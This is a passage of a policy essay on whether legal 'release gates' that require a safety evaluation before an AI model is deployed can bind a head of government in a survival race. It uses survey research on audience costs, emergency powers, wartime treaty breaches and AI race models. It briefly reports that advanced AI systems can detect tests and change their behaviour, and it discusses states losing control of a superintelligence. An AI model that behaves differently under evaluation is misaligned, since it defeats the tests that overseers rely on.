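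Legislators can do the most to enforce the rule, because they can remove the head of government if she breaks it. But they may know nothing of a breach for weeks unless the law requires her to brief them. A legislator who does find out has to decide whether to bring down a government during a crisis, and will look foolish if the others don't follow. Her coalition partners are better placed, since they meet in cabinet and can make the decision together. She may even gain from being accountable to them. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) argues that a leader's supporters need a forum where they can judge him jointly, and that a leader who accepts such a constraint can have an advantage over rivals for power.

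Allied governments might notice a breach through shared command systems or intelligence work, and they could withhold information or equipment. But that would weaken a partner facing a common rival, and an ally that relies on the new model for protection may welcome its early release.

Voters see only what the others tell them. Voting against her costs them almost nothing, but the next election may be three years away.

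The people who know most are therefore the least able to punish her, and p depends on whether their knowledge gets from the laboratory to the legislature. For that to happen, a member of staff must believe that legislators will act on the information, and legislators must believe that their colleagues will too.

### "Adequate safety" or "the signed report"

The wording of the gate affects every step of enforcement. Suppose the law forbids deployment until the model has shown "adequate safety". To report a breach, an engineer has to argue that the results so far are inadequate. Proving that could take hundreds of pages of secret test data, and the ministry will have experts who disagree. Legislators who want to avoid a fight can accept the ministry's view in good conscience.

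If the law says "no deployment before the evaluator has signed its report", the engineer needs the date the ministry began using the model and the date the evaluator signed. A legislator with no technical training can compare the two dates, and knows that every other legislator can too.

A checkable standard makes punishment more likely than a vague one. Suppose a breach brings the leader down only if the laboratory's staff and her coalition partners each conclude that she broke the law. Under the vague standard, each group has a 60 per cent chance of concluding this, independently of the other, so the chance that both do is 36 per cent. Under the checkable standard, each has a 95 per cent chance, and the joint chance is about 90 per cent. Her coalition is still worth 50 points to her, so the expected punishment is 18 points under the vague standard and about 45 under the checkable one. The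 head start is worth 30 points, so she breaks the vague rule and keeps the checkable one. The example favours the checkable rule because it assumes that people who see a breach always act on it.

Checkable rules also have weaknesses. A government that controls the evaluator can still have it sign too early. Leaders can also dispute what the rule's other terms mean. The head of government might call the ministry's use of the model a "field trial" rather than deployment, so drafters need to define "deployment" as carefully as they define the report.

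Levinson suggests a more general reason for caution, which is that Americans may read their constitution literally when little depends on it and loosely when a lot does. They treat its exact provisions, such as the minimum age of a president, as beyond argument, but he quotes the legal scholar David Strauss's remark that "the text matters most for the least important questions". On this view, a clear line makes it harder for the groups to pretend that no one broke the rule, but they will still do so if they want the result badly enough.

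### When the public wants the breach

In Weingast's game, group A wants the ruler stopped. But in the two-month case, the head of government might announce on television that a hostile state is weeks from fielding a powerful model, and that she has put the country's own model into service early to meet the threat. Many people might be relieved. They would all see the breach and agree that it was one, so the first two conditions would be met, but each group would learn from the clear line only that she had done what most of them wanted.

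In Levinson's modern version of Madison's habeas corpus example, a president responds to a series of terrorist attacks by ordering detentions without legal authority, and most officials and a large majority of the public support him. Whether one says that he violated the constitution or that the country in effect amended it, the limit would be gone in practice.

A chapter on the *logic of commitment* gives a partial answer. Citizens who drop a law when it becomes inconvenient can no longer rely on one another to enforce the laws they need, so they may defend a law that works against them. This extends B's reasoning in the repeated game to laws that B dislikes. The reasoning holds if people benefit enough from the legal system as a whole and expect to keep living under it.

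Fear for the state's survival weakens that last expectation. B helped A because the future losses it would avoid, worth 8 points, outweighed the 1 point it would lose by resisting. Suppose B now believes that the state has only a 40 per cent chance of surviving any given year, whatever B does about the gate. B then values next year at 32 per cent of this one instead of 80 per cent, and its future losses from a broken alliance shrink to just under 1 point. B would now lose slightly more by helping A than by refusing, even though the ruler, the rule and the loss from resisting are unchanged. This would change if B thought an untested model could itself bring down the state, because enforcing the gate would then help the state survive.

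## Whether breaking rules costs leaders anything

The 50 points that the head of government would lose with her coalition are invented. Political scientists have tried to measure what real leaders lose. Most describe an imaginary leader to survey respondents, change one detail at random and compare the answers. Respondents usually punish a leader who breaks a promise or a rule, though much less when he belongs to their own party. But scholars who search the history of actual crises find little punishment.

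### Leaders who break their word abroad

Much of this research goes back to a 1994 article in which Fearon asked why a state should believe another's threat of war. His answer was "audience costs", the support a leader loses at home by making a threat in public and then backing down. Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain the argument in *The Cost of Empty Threats* before attacking it. A leader who gives up a disputed province loses the same whether he does it on the first day or the fortieth, but if he has threatened war in the meantime, he also loses support for having bluffed. Accepting that risk shows the other side that he is serious and may give him a reason to fight that he lacked before. Fearon expected democracies to do better in crises because voters can punish their leaders.

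The theory is relevant to release gates because a gate is also a public commitment. A head of government who has promised to respect a gate breaks both her promise and the law if she deploys an AI system early.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) was the first direct test of the theory. Tomz surveyed 1,127 American adults about a country that invades its neighbour. Some read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he threatened to drive the invaders back and then sent no troops. The invader won in both versions. Disapproval of the president was 33 per cent when he stayed out and 49 per cent when he bluffed, so the empty threat raised disapproval by 16 percentage points. The penalty appeared under a wide range of circumstances, and it grew when the president had escalated further before backing down.

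Part of that penalty may be for threatening war at all, which some people dislike whether or not the president follows through. To separate this from the penalty for inconsistency, Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, added a president who made the threat and carried it out. If he does worse than the president who stayed out, respondents are punishing belligerence, and any further loss for the president who backed down is the penalty for inconsistency. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the answer depends heavily on who the leader's supporters are. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, also questioned the usual explanation, that voters punish empty threats because they damage the nation's reputation. Tomz's estimate of 16 points is therefore probably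 too high for the penalty for inconsistency alone.

A gate is a promise not to act, whereas Tomz's president promised to act and didn't. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy, Poast and colleagues (2015) tested a case closer to the gate. They reasoned that if people value consistency, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in. Respondents did punish him, but less than they punished one who abandoned a threat. A head of government who breaks the gate resembles the president who goes in, so she can expect the smaller penalty.

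A leader who breaks a rule may also keep the support of people who like what she did. Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2012) used a survey experiment on international trade agreements to test whether audiences care more about consistency or about the policy itself. People who already favoured or opposed trade barriers reacted only weakly to news that their leader had broken an agreement. The news mainly moved people with no opinion on trade. In the two-month case, most people would have an opinion about whether a hostile state should get there first, so news of a broken rule might move few of them.

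Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found "hardly any". They found no case in which a public that opposed force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where the costs appeared, the public had wanted a hard line before the leader threatened anything, so it may have punished him for defying its wishes rather than for breaking his word.

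Some scholars give two reasons why leaders can back down from threats with little punishment at home, and both apply to a gate. First, leaders rarely commit themselves without a loophole. A leader who wants to back down can say that the enemy's missiles are not the kind he warned about, or that boycotting the enemy's Olympics carried out the threat. Second, the public cares more about what a policy achieves than about whether it matches an earlier statement. A head of government could make similar excuses for bypassing a gate, for example that the interim test results were good enough to satisfy the law's purpose.

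Snyder and Borghard acknowledge a problem with this evidence, which they credit to the political scientist Kenneth Schultz. Leaders who expect heavy punishment for bluffing do not bluff, so audience costs may be largest where nobody can observe them. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but they think the main reason is that such bluffs are bad policy. Their cases are good evidence against Fearon's claim that audience costs are central to crises, but weaker evidence that leaders never think about such costs.

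### Leaders who overstep at home

Polls on surveillance under Bush and Obama could not show whether Americans were reacting to the law or to the president's party. An experiment can separate the two by varying one and holding the other constant.

In *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?* (2017), Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner used five experiments within nationally representative surveys to study how Americans judge presidents who act without Congress. Respondents judged such action mostly by whether they shared the president's party and liked the policy. They did not instinctively reject it as a threat to the constitution.

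Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski reached a more hopeful conclusion. In three national survey experiments published in 2018, they compared a policy that the president achieved alone with the same policy passed by Congress. Respondents thought less of the president and the policy when he had acted alone. The drop was largest among people who supported his goal, perhaps because his opponents already thought little of him. In their book *No Blank Check* (2022), Reeves and Rogowski argue that Americans have views about presidential power that are separate from their views of the president, and that these views limit what he can do without losing public support.

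A president who acts alone is often within his legal powers, so both studies tested something milder than rule-breaking. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik's *Democracy in America?* (2020) came closer to testing a breach. It asked about 1,700 Americans to choose repeatedly between two imaginary candidates whose party, policies and background varied at random. Some candidates had taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor should ignore rulings by judges from the other party. These candidates lost about 11.7 per cent of the vote. The loss fell to about 3.5 per cent in pairings that resembled real elections, where each candidate held the usual views of his party. Only about 13 per cent of respondents would switch to the other party's candidate because their own had taken an undemocratic position.

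A penalty of 3.5 percentage points would rarely change the result of an election unless it was close. A candidate heading for 54 per cent of the vote, for example, would still win with 50.5 per cent.

Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, the May 2017 special election for Congress in Montana. The night before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many Montanans had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare those ballots with the ones cast the next day. Gianforte won, and he lost support mainly in politically moderate places. An assault on a journalist is not quite a breach of a constitutional rule, but this is one of the few cases where researchers can compare votes cast before and after voters learned of a candidate's misconduct.

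### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment held fixed. Tomz kept the outcome of the invasion the same, and Reeves and Rogowski kept the policy the same, so their respondents had little to judge except the leader's conduct. Those designs are good for testing whether conduct matters at all. Graham and Svolik made respondents choose between a candidate's conduct and their own party, which is a better way to learn how much conduct matters. All of these results would follow if most people disliked rule-breaking a little and the other party far more.

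Survey respondents also get unusually good information. Each is told of the broken promise in a sentence or two, and nobody denies it. Real voters depend on journalists to find out. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that Fearon's theory implicitly assumes a free press for this reason. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco estimated audience costs from countries' behaviour in disputes. They likewise found that the size of these costs depends partly on a free press and the rules for appointing or removing the executive.

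A real leader can also respond to criticism. In a 2012 experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that a president who backed down lost much less support if he explained that new information had changed his mind. The head of government in the two-month case could give such an explanation, since intelligence officers have just told her about the rival's model. If the report is secret, voters have to decide whether to believe her without seeing it.

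A leader may also lose support by keeping the rule. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz showed that presidents lose support by backing down but did not compare this with the support they lose by going to war. They ran two large experiments that measured approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. A leader deciding whether to break a release gate has to make the same kind of comparison. Suppose a head of government would lose 10 points of approval by breaking the gate, but 15 if she waited and the rival deployed first. If she is sure the rival would, she loses less approval by breaking the law, even though a poll that asked only about the breach would correctly show that voters punish it.

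Finally, low approval does not by itself remove a leader from office. Survey respondents give up nothing by disapproving, and a president can govern for years with poor ratings. The surveys also leave out the people who can remove a leader between elections. In the two-month case, the punishment was the loss of a coalition, and no experiment on voters measures how coalition partners behave. But partners watch the polls, so even a small shift among voters may affect what they dare to do.

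### Emergencies that break the constitution

Governments that declare a state of emergency provide evidence from outside the laboratory. About nine in ten of the world's constitutions contain emergency provisions, which typically set who may declare an emergency, on what grounds and for how long. Christian Bjørnskov, Stefan Voigt and Mahdi Khesali studied governments that broke these rules in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022).

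To identify a violation, a researcher has to compare what a government did with what its own constitution required at the time. Suppose a constitution says that parliament must approve an emergency within a week. If the president never asks parliament, that is a violation. If another country's constitution lets the president declare an emergency alone and renew it indefinitely, he can bypass parliament legally. A country can therefore have no violations because its leaders show restraint or because its rules require nothing of them. Ranking AI release gates by their number of breaches would have the same problem, since the gate with the fewest requirements might have no breaches.

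Schultz's difficulty with bluffs recurs here, because even a perfect count of violations could not show how many the law prevented. In the same way, a count of waivers cannot show how many a gate discouraged. If one country's leaders want to break the rules ten times but dare to only twice, and another's want to break them twice and do so both times, each country has two violations on record.

Some breaches are also missing from the data because the government never declared an emergency. A president who finds the procedure too demanding can detain people under an ordinary policing law, or without any legal authority. Strict rules might then reduce the number of declared emergencies without changing how the government treats its opponents.

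To find out whether rules deter leaders, researchers can look for actions that leaders considered and dropped. The evidence is in cabinet minutes, legal advice and memoirs, which usually appear decades later and in fragments. Researchers can also compare similar countries facing similar crises under different rules, but countries choose their constitutions, and those that adopt strict limits may be the ones whose leaders would have behaved well anyway.

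### What Americans say about AI, and how they voted in 2026

If voters cared enough about AI safety, they might punish a leader who broke a gate more than these experiments suggest. Americans say they want rules. In the spring of 2025, Gallup surveyed about 3,100 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed with fewer rules. Among Democrats, 88 per cent wanted to keep the rules, as did 79 per cent of Republicans.

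Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants much stricter regulation, cited the four-in-five figure after the midterm elections of November 2026. He added that 67 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

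These large majorities cross party lines, which is rare in American politics. But Gallup asked about slower development in general, without asking people to imagine that a hostile state was two months from deploying a powerful model, or that a president they had voted for wanted an exception. Responses to surveys by Chaudoin and by Graham and Svolik suggest that both would matter.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterms, in which AI was one issue among many. By the day after the vote, they had 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 228 of the 435 House seats, with 68 House races still uncalled, according to The Indian Express's *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). The Associated Press, in *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, attributed the result to frustration over high prices, the war with Iran and government corruption. Wiblin thought AI was "maybe the fourth or fifth"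 most important cause of the backlash. His placing it outside the top three is fairly persuasive because he has reason to want AI to be important.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who campaigned on voters' unease about the data centres AI companies were building. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel made his work on the state's AI law central to his campaign and took a seat from a Republican. Some Democrats treated the results as a mandate to act against the industry.

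Opposition to data centres is weak evidence for such a mandate. CBS News reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own communities. But a voter can hold that view and still choose a candidate for other reasons, and may have no view on whether the government should wait for a safety test.

Voters had not clearly decided whom to blame, either. In a New York Times/Siena poll that September, slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). President Trump opposed binding AI regulation, so this edge would be hard to explain if most Americans wanted such rules and blamed his party for their absence.

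Campaign spending offers another way to see whether AI policy sways votes, but the overall win rates mislead. Public First, a group that wants stricter rules and has funding from people at Anthropic, saw 10 of its 17 congressional candidates elected (59 per cent). Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules and has the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among its backers, saw 41 of its 48 elected (85 per cent), but NDTV Profit notes that it backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at competitive races. Of the twelve that news organisations had called by the next morning, the side supported by crypto and AI groups had lost nine. Her count mixes the two industries, and in a year when Democrats won in Kansas and South Carolina, many of the Republicans who lost would have done so whoever paid for their advertisements.

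The closest thing to a vote on an AI safety law was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, in which Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost his bid for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, won his race for the House in November, as Rutinel did in Colorado. Three results from very different districts are weak evidence of what voters wanted.

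*Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026), by the Associated Press, reports that about 7 in 10 midterm voters said Congress was not doing enough to check the president. The figure comes from a survey of about 80,000 voters that PBS News published as *AP Voter Poll* (2026). It may overstate how ready the public is to punish a breach, because many of those voters disliked this president, and the surveillance polls suggest that some would worry less about checks under one they liked.

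No president had broken a release gate before the election, so voters had no breach to judge. Their words and actions are consistent with a broad, sincere wish for AI safety rules that rarely decides how they vote.

### When the cost is large

In South Korea, a leader who broke the rules did suffer serious consequences, and quickly. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, saying he had to protect the country from North Korean communist forces and from enemies of the state at home. The constitution allows martial law only in war or a comparable emergency, and requires the president to lift it if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Within three hours, 190 members had got into the building, some of them past soldiers, and all 190, including 18 from Yoon's own party, had voted to demand that he lift it. He did so before dawn.

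Yoon's party then nearly kept him in office. Impeachment needed 200 of the 300 votes, and the opposition had 192. On 7 December most of the ruling party's members boycotted the vote, and the motion failed. A week later 204 members voted for impeachment, so at least 12 of them came from his party. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

Everybody knew of the breach while it was still going on, so the members of the Assembly could stop it rather than decide months later whether to punish it. By contrast, Montanans who had mailed their ballots before Gianforte assaulted the reporter could not change their votes. Timing would matter at least as much for a gate. If the head of government's coalition partners learn in the first week that the ministry is using an untested model, they can make her switch it off. By the tenth week, the evaluators have finished, the model may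 have passed, and she can say that no harm came of it.

Yoon had announced the decision himself, so it was clear who was responsible. Breaches of a gate could be much harder to attribute. A ministry might extend a pilot project in small steps until half the army was using the model, and each official could say that someone else had approved it. The leaders Snyder and Borghard studied escaped punishment for vague threats in a similar way, because voters could not hold them to a specific commitment.

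Yoon's own party supplied the deciding votes. Graham and Svolik found that voters rarely desert a leader of their own party without prompting, and such voters can dismiss the opposition's complaints as politics. They have a harder time dismissing a minister who resigns, or a dozen members of the governing party who vote with the other side. In a parliamentary system, politicians who break with the leader may not need much support from voters. If the head of government has a majority of four seats, three members who change sides can bring her down that week, before any election.

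South Korea is only one case, and conditions there made it more likely that a leader would be punished for breaking the rules. Many voters remembered military rule, and there was no attack on the night Yoon declared martial law. He named a real enemy with a large army across the border, but too few people in his own party believed it was about to act.

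## Why a rivalry for survival is the hardest case

Yoon fell because enough members of his own party did not believe in his emergency. Suppose the head of government in the two-month case is more convincing, and her coalition partners agree that the rival threatens the country's existence. Her argument for breaking the gate then has four premises:

1. The state's survival outranks any rule.
2. Breaking this rule improves the chance of survival.
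3. Punishment comes later, and only if the state survives.
4. The rival will not keep an equal rule.

The argument changes both sides of p × S ≥ G. If survival matters more than anything else and a breach makes it more likely, G, her gain from the breach, is enormous. If she expects punishment only in a future that may never arrive, p × S shrinks. A rival that ignores its own limits makes waiting look pointless as well as dangerous. But each premise faces a serious objection, and AI raises another that few earlier weapons did.

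### Whether survival outranks every rule

Madison thought it vain to set constitutional barriers against self-preservation. The International Court of Justice considered a similar claim in its 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The United Nations General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The court answered that this would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But it could not "conclude definitively" whether the same was true in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Its reasons were every state's right to survival and many states' long reliance on nuclear deterrence.

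The judges split seven to seven on this answer, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote to pass it. The court was less divided over the general rule than the tie suggests. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, points out that three of the seven dissenters thought nuclear weapons were illegal without exception, so ten of the fourteen judges accepted that their use was at least generally illegal.

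The judges also disagreed about what the gap meant. Judge Guillaume reasoned that if the law gives no guidance in the extreme case, states are free to do as they think fit. Bedjaoui denied that the court had left states this freedom, and thought it very rash to rank the survival of a state above that of humanity. Vice-President Schwebel dissented sharply, complaining that the court had found that it had "no opinion" on the supreme issue of the age.

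The opinion gives the head of government less support than it might seem to. The court declined to say that survival outranks the law. It was also discussing self-defence, which the UN Charter allows "if an armed attack occurs", and only by means that are necessary and proportionate. A rival that deploys an AI model first has not attacked anyone. To rely on the opinion, she would have to argue that falling behind is as bad as an invasion. She might believe that, but the court's hesitation was about self-defence and does not extend to her case.

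But judges can only settle what a state is legally allowed to do. A leader who is sure the country will otherwise perish might break the law whatever the judges decide, so how states have behaved in war is better evidence.

### Whether breaking the rule helps

A rule that slows people down in an emergency can still save lives. The political theorist Stephen Holmes argued this in a 2009 article on the American response to the attacks of September 2001. Posner retells Holmes's main example in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11* before attacking it. Holmes's daughter was in an emergency room with a serious injury and needed blood. One nurse read the blood type aloud from the bag, and another read it from the girl's chart. Then they swapped and read both again. Hospitals accept this delay because they have learned that staff often make basic errors of this kind,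 and that giving the wrong blood is a bigger risk than losing the time.

Posner replies that the protocol works because one transfusion is much like another. He contrasts a rule, such as a speed limit, with a standard, such as "drive carefully". A rule is easy to apply because it makes people ignore some things that matter, but for the same reason it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Even medical staff, he says, will skip washing their hands if they learn that the tap water is tainted. Legislatures should therefore write rules for situations that recur and leave unusual ones to judgment. In September 2001 officials did not know how many attackers were still in the country or what they planned. Nothing like it had happened before, so they had no useful protocol to follow.

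Which side is right about a release gate depends on which part of the situation is new. The rival's progress may be as unfamiliar as the attacks of 2001 were. But the gate only requires the head of government to find out what a model does before she relies on it, not to handle the rival in a particular way. An established evaluator will have tested many earlier models. Posner himself concedes in a footnote that a second attack by al-Qaeda would weaken the argument for deferring to the executive, because officials would know more by then. By the same reasoning, the case for obeying a gate is stronger after its fiftieth model than after its first.

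Some of Posner's other points are harder to answer. Terrorists benefit from knowing how a government hunts them, whereas patients have no reason to outwit a hospital's protocol. AI models may be more like the terrorists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that advanced systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adapt their behaviour. Evaluators may therefore have to keep the tests secret, though the duty to wait for their report can still be public. Posner also observes that the Bush administration wrote plenty of protocols for its subordinates but never applied them to itself, whereas a release gate has to bind the person at the top. Delay is a further problem, since the nurses' check takes moments and a patient who had to wait two months for blood would die.

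Holmes's example therefore shows that speed and survival are different, but it can't show that two months of testing is worth the delay. That depends on how likely the test is to find a problem and how bad the problem would be.

### Whether anyone will be left to punish her

In the earlier arithmetic, an expected punishment of 30 points was just enough to offset the head of government's gain from a head start. If she also thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the state will fall before parliament can punish her, the expected punishment drops to 0.7 × 30 = 21 points. That no longer offsets the gain, so she breaks the rule.

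Katzke and Futerman (2024) take a similar view of promises between states in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper about a race to superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that publicly promises restraint risks its credibility if it breaks its word, but they think no realistic commitment of this kind can outweigh a threat to the state's survival.

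Some punishments are immediate, though. South Korea's legislators voted against Yoon's martial law decree within three hours, and an engineer who refuses to copy the model to the ministry's machines stops the breach on the day of the order. These reactions happen right away, so the possibility that the state will fall next year does not weaken them.

If the leader thinks the breach will save the state, she should also expect a surviving parliament that can hold an inquiry into what she did. She may hope that parliament will be grateful instead. Congress, for example, authorized Lincoln to suspend habeas corpus two years after he had started doing so. But that hope concerns p, the chance of punishment in a state that survives, and she would have to weigh p even if no rival threatened the country's existence.

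### Gas and submarines in the Second World War

After the First World War, governments agreed to limit the use of two weapons that had made it notorious. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war. The London Protocol of 1936 barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Britain and Germany had accepted both treaties before they went to war in September 1939.

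The submarine rule collapsed within a year. On the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. The submarine's captain had disobeyed his orders, but Germany relaxed those orders step by step, and in August 1940 it declared a total blockade of the waters around Britain. By then British submarines were also sinking ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

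The rule against gas largely held between the same enemies. Britain and Germany both had large stocks, but neither used them against the other's troops or cities. The Nazi government did murder people with gas on an enormous scale in its death camps, where the victims could not retaliate.

Both states had accepted both rules, so the law alone cannot explain the difference. But the two rules required different things. Britain, like many other states, had reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first, so keeping the ban did not leave it defenceless. A captain who obeyed the submarine rule lost much of what made a submarine useful, because he had to give up surprise and come to the surface, where an armed merchant ship could fire on him or report his position by radio.

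Fear of retaliation explains more. Britain and Germany could each have gassed the other's cities. At sea the threat was unequal, because Britain relied on imported food and fuel, while Germany depended much less on shipping. Japan's conduct also fits this explanation. Its army repeatedly used gas in China against soldiers who had no gas to use in return and often had no masks. It largely refrained from using gas against American troops, and President Roosevelt had publicly threatened retaliation in June 1942. Japan had signed but not ratified the Geneva Protocol, but that was true in both cases and so doesn't explain the difference.

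The political scientist Jeffrey Legro preferred a third explanation. In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), he compared British and German restraint in submarine warfare, the bombing of cities and the use of gas. He concluded that each armed service's culture, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight, predicted restraint better than treaties or the strategic balance did. German naval officers prized the submarine as a weapon against trade and pressed for looser orders. Army officers in both countries tended to see gas as clumsy and unsuited to the war they wanted to fight, so they made few plans to use it first.

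These explanations overlap, and there are too few cases to separate them cleanly. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to study a gas attack on Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate, and he complained that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". Fear of retaliation, military opinion and moral feeling all weighed against the attack.

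The cases closest to a rivalry for survival are the most useful here, and they conflict. In the summer of 1940, when Britain expected an invasion, its leaders prepared to use mustard gas on German troops landing on the beaches, even if Germany had not used gas first. That supports the view that survival outranks the rule, although Germany never invaded, so nobody knows whether Britain would have used the gas. In the spring of 1945, the collapsing German state had thousands of tons of nerve agent, a type of weapon the Allies had not developed, and still did not use it. Hitler's advisers had wrongly told him that the Allies probably had it too, and his air force could no longer deliver much of it. Even so, Germany kept to the limit when its government's survival was at stake, which counts against that view.

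The war also shows that a breach may go unpunished when both sides have broken the same rule. When the Allies tried Admiral Karl Dönitz at Nuremberg, the judges declined to base his sentence on breaches of the submarine rules because Britain and the United States had broken them too, citing Britain's order for the Skagerrak and American practice in the Pacific.

Rivals did therefore sometimes keep an equal rule, when it burdened them little and each could enforce it by retaliating in kind. A release gate would be harder to enforce than the gas ban, because a secret deployment, unlike a gas attack, may have no witnesses. Legro also argues that much depends on what the armed forces want. Generals who have planned a campaign around a new model will press for it, as the German navy pressed for its submarines, while generals who distrust untested software may welcome the two months.

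### A test for a danger to the state itself

The gate exists partly to find out whether anyone can control the model. If nobody can, the model is not the working weapon assumed so far, and it may destroy the state that deployed it. Physicists considered a similar danger before the first atomic test, when they asked whether the explosion might ignite the earth's atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote one of them, Arthur Compton, who thought it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

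*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition makes such risks worse. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two teams. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0.5 if its rival does, so its enmity, the amount it loses when the rival wins instead, is 0.5. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI stays under control if it wins, and each unit of safety reduces the team's speed by one unit. One team starts 0.3 ahead.

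If the leading team chooses full safety, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.7, which gives the follower a payoff of almost 0.7 instead of the 0.5 it would get by losing. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.6. The follower would then have to go below 0.3 to win, and it can get 0.3 by losing (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try. The leader wins, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

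In this version, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity doubles to 1, so that losing the race is as bad as a disaster, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. A rivalry for survival is the case where enmity is highest. A longer lead increases safety, and with a lead of 0.5 and the original enmity of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe.

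The full model also allows for more teams. *Racing to the precipice* reports that extra teams increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that information about the other teams' progress does too. In the two-month case, an accurate intelligence report might therefore make a disaster more likely, because a leader who knows that the rival is close behind also knows that she cannot put much effort into safety without losing her lead.

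The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any other army. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, an owner that lost control of the system would face something stronger than its own army. They also think that only very rapid progress could produce such an advantage, and that rapid progress leaves the least time to work out methods of control.

They accept that a state may race anyway. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and that the result will be either loss of control or Chinese supremacy, which it considers just as bad. A state concerned only with survival builds the system because that carries the lower risk.

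Their answer is to reduce the 20. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. If x is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10x and racing is worth 1 + x. Holding back is better whenever x is more than one in nine, so a state could settle for quite imperfect inspection of its rival. But this result depends heavily on the reward for joint restraint. If that reward were 3 points instead of 10, each state would hold back only if it thought the other more likely than not to do the same. If a lone racer could expect more than 10, each would race whatever the other did.

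Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found that pausing is in a state's own interest, even if its rival races, when the state is well ahead and fears catastrophe enough. Their model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and allows an uncontrolled AI to be worse than losing to the rival. Under those conditions, the leading state could truthfully say that its rival will not keep an equal rule, but this would not justify breaching its own. When the two states are nearly level, as in the two-month case, both are more likely to race. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its conclusion also depends on how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be, which no model can settle.

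### Five points against two, or against eight

Invented numbers can illustrate the head of government's choice. If she waits for the evaluation, she has a 20 per cent chance of losing the race and a 3 per cent chance of losing control of the model. Skipping the evaluation cuts the chance of losing the race by 5 percentage points. It also raises the chance of losing control, by 2 points in a mild case and 8 in a severe one, because nobody will have looked for the faults the evaluation might find. In this simplified example, either outcome ends the state, and the two never happen together.

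| | Wait for the test | Skip it, mild case | Skip it, severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the race | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Chance of losing control | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| Chance that the state ends | 23% | 20% | 26% |

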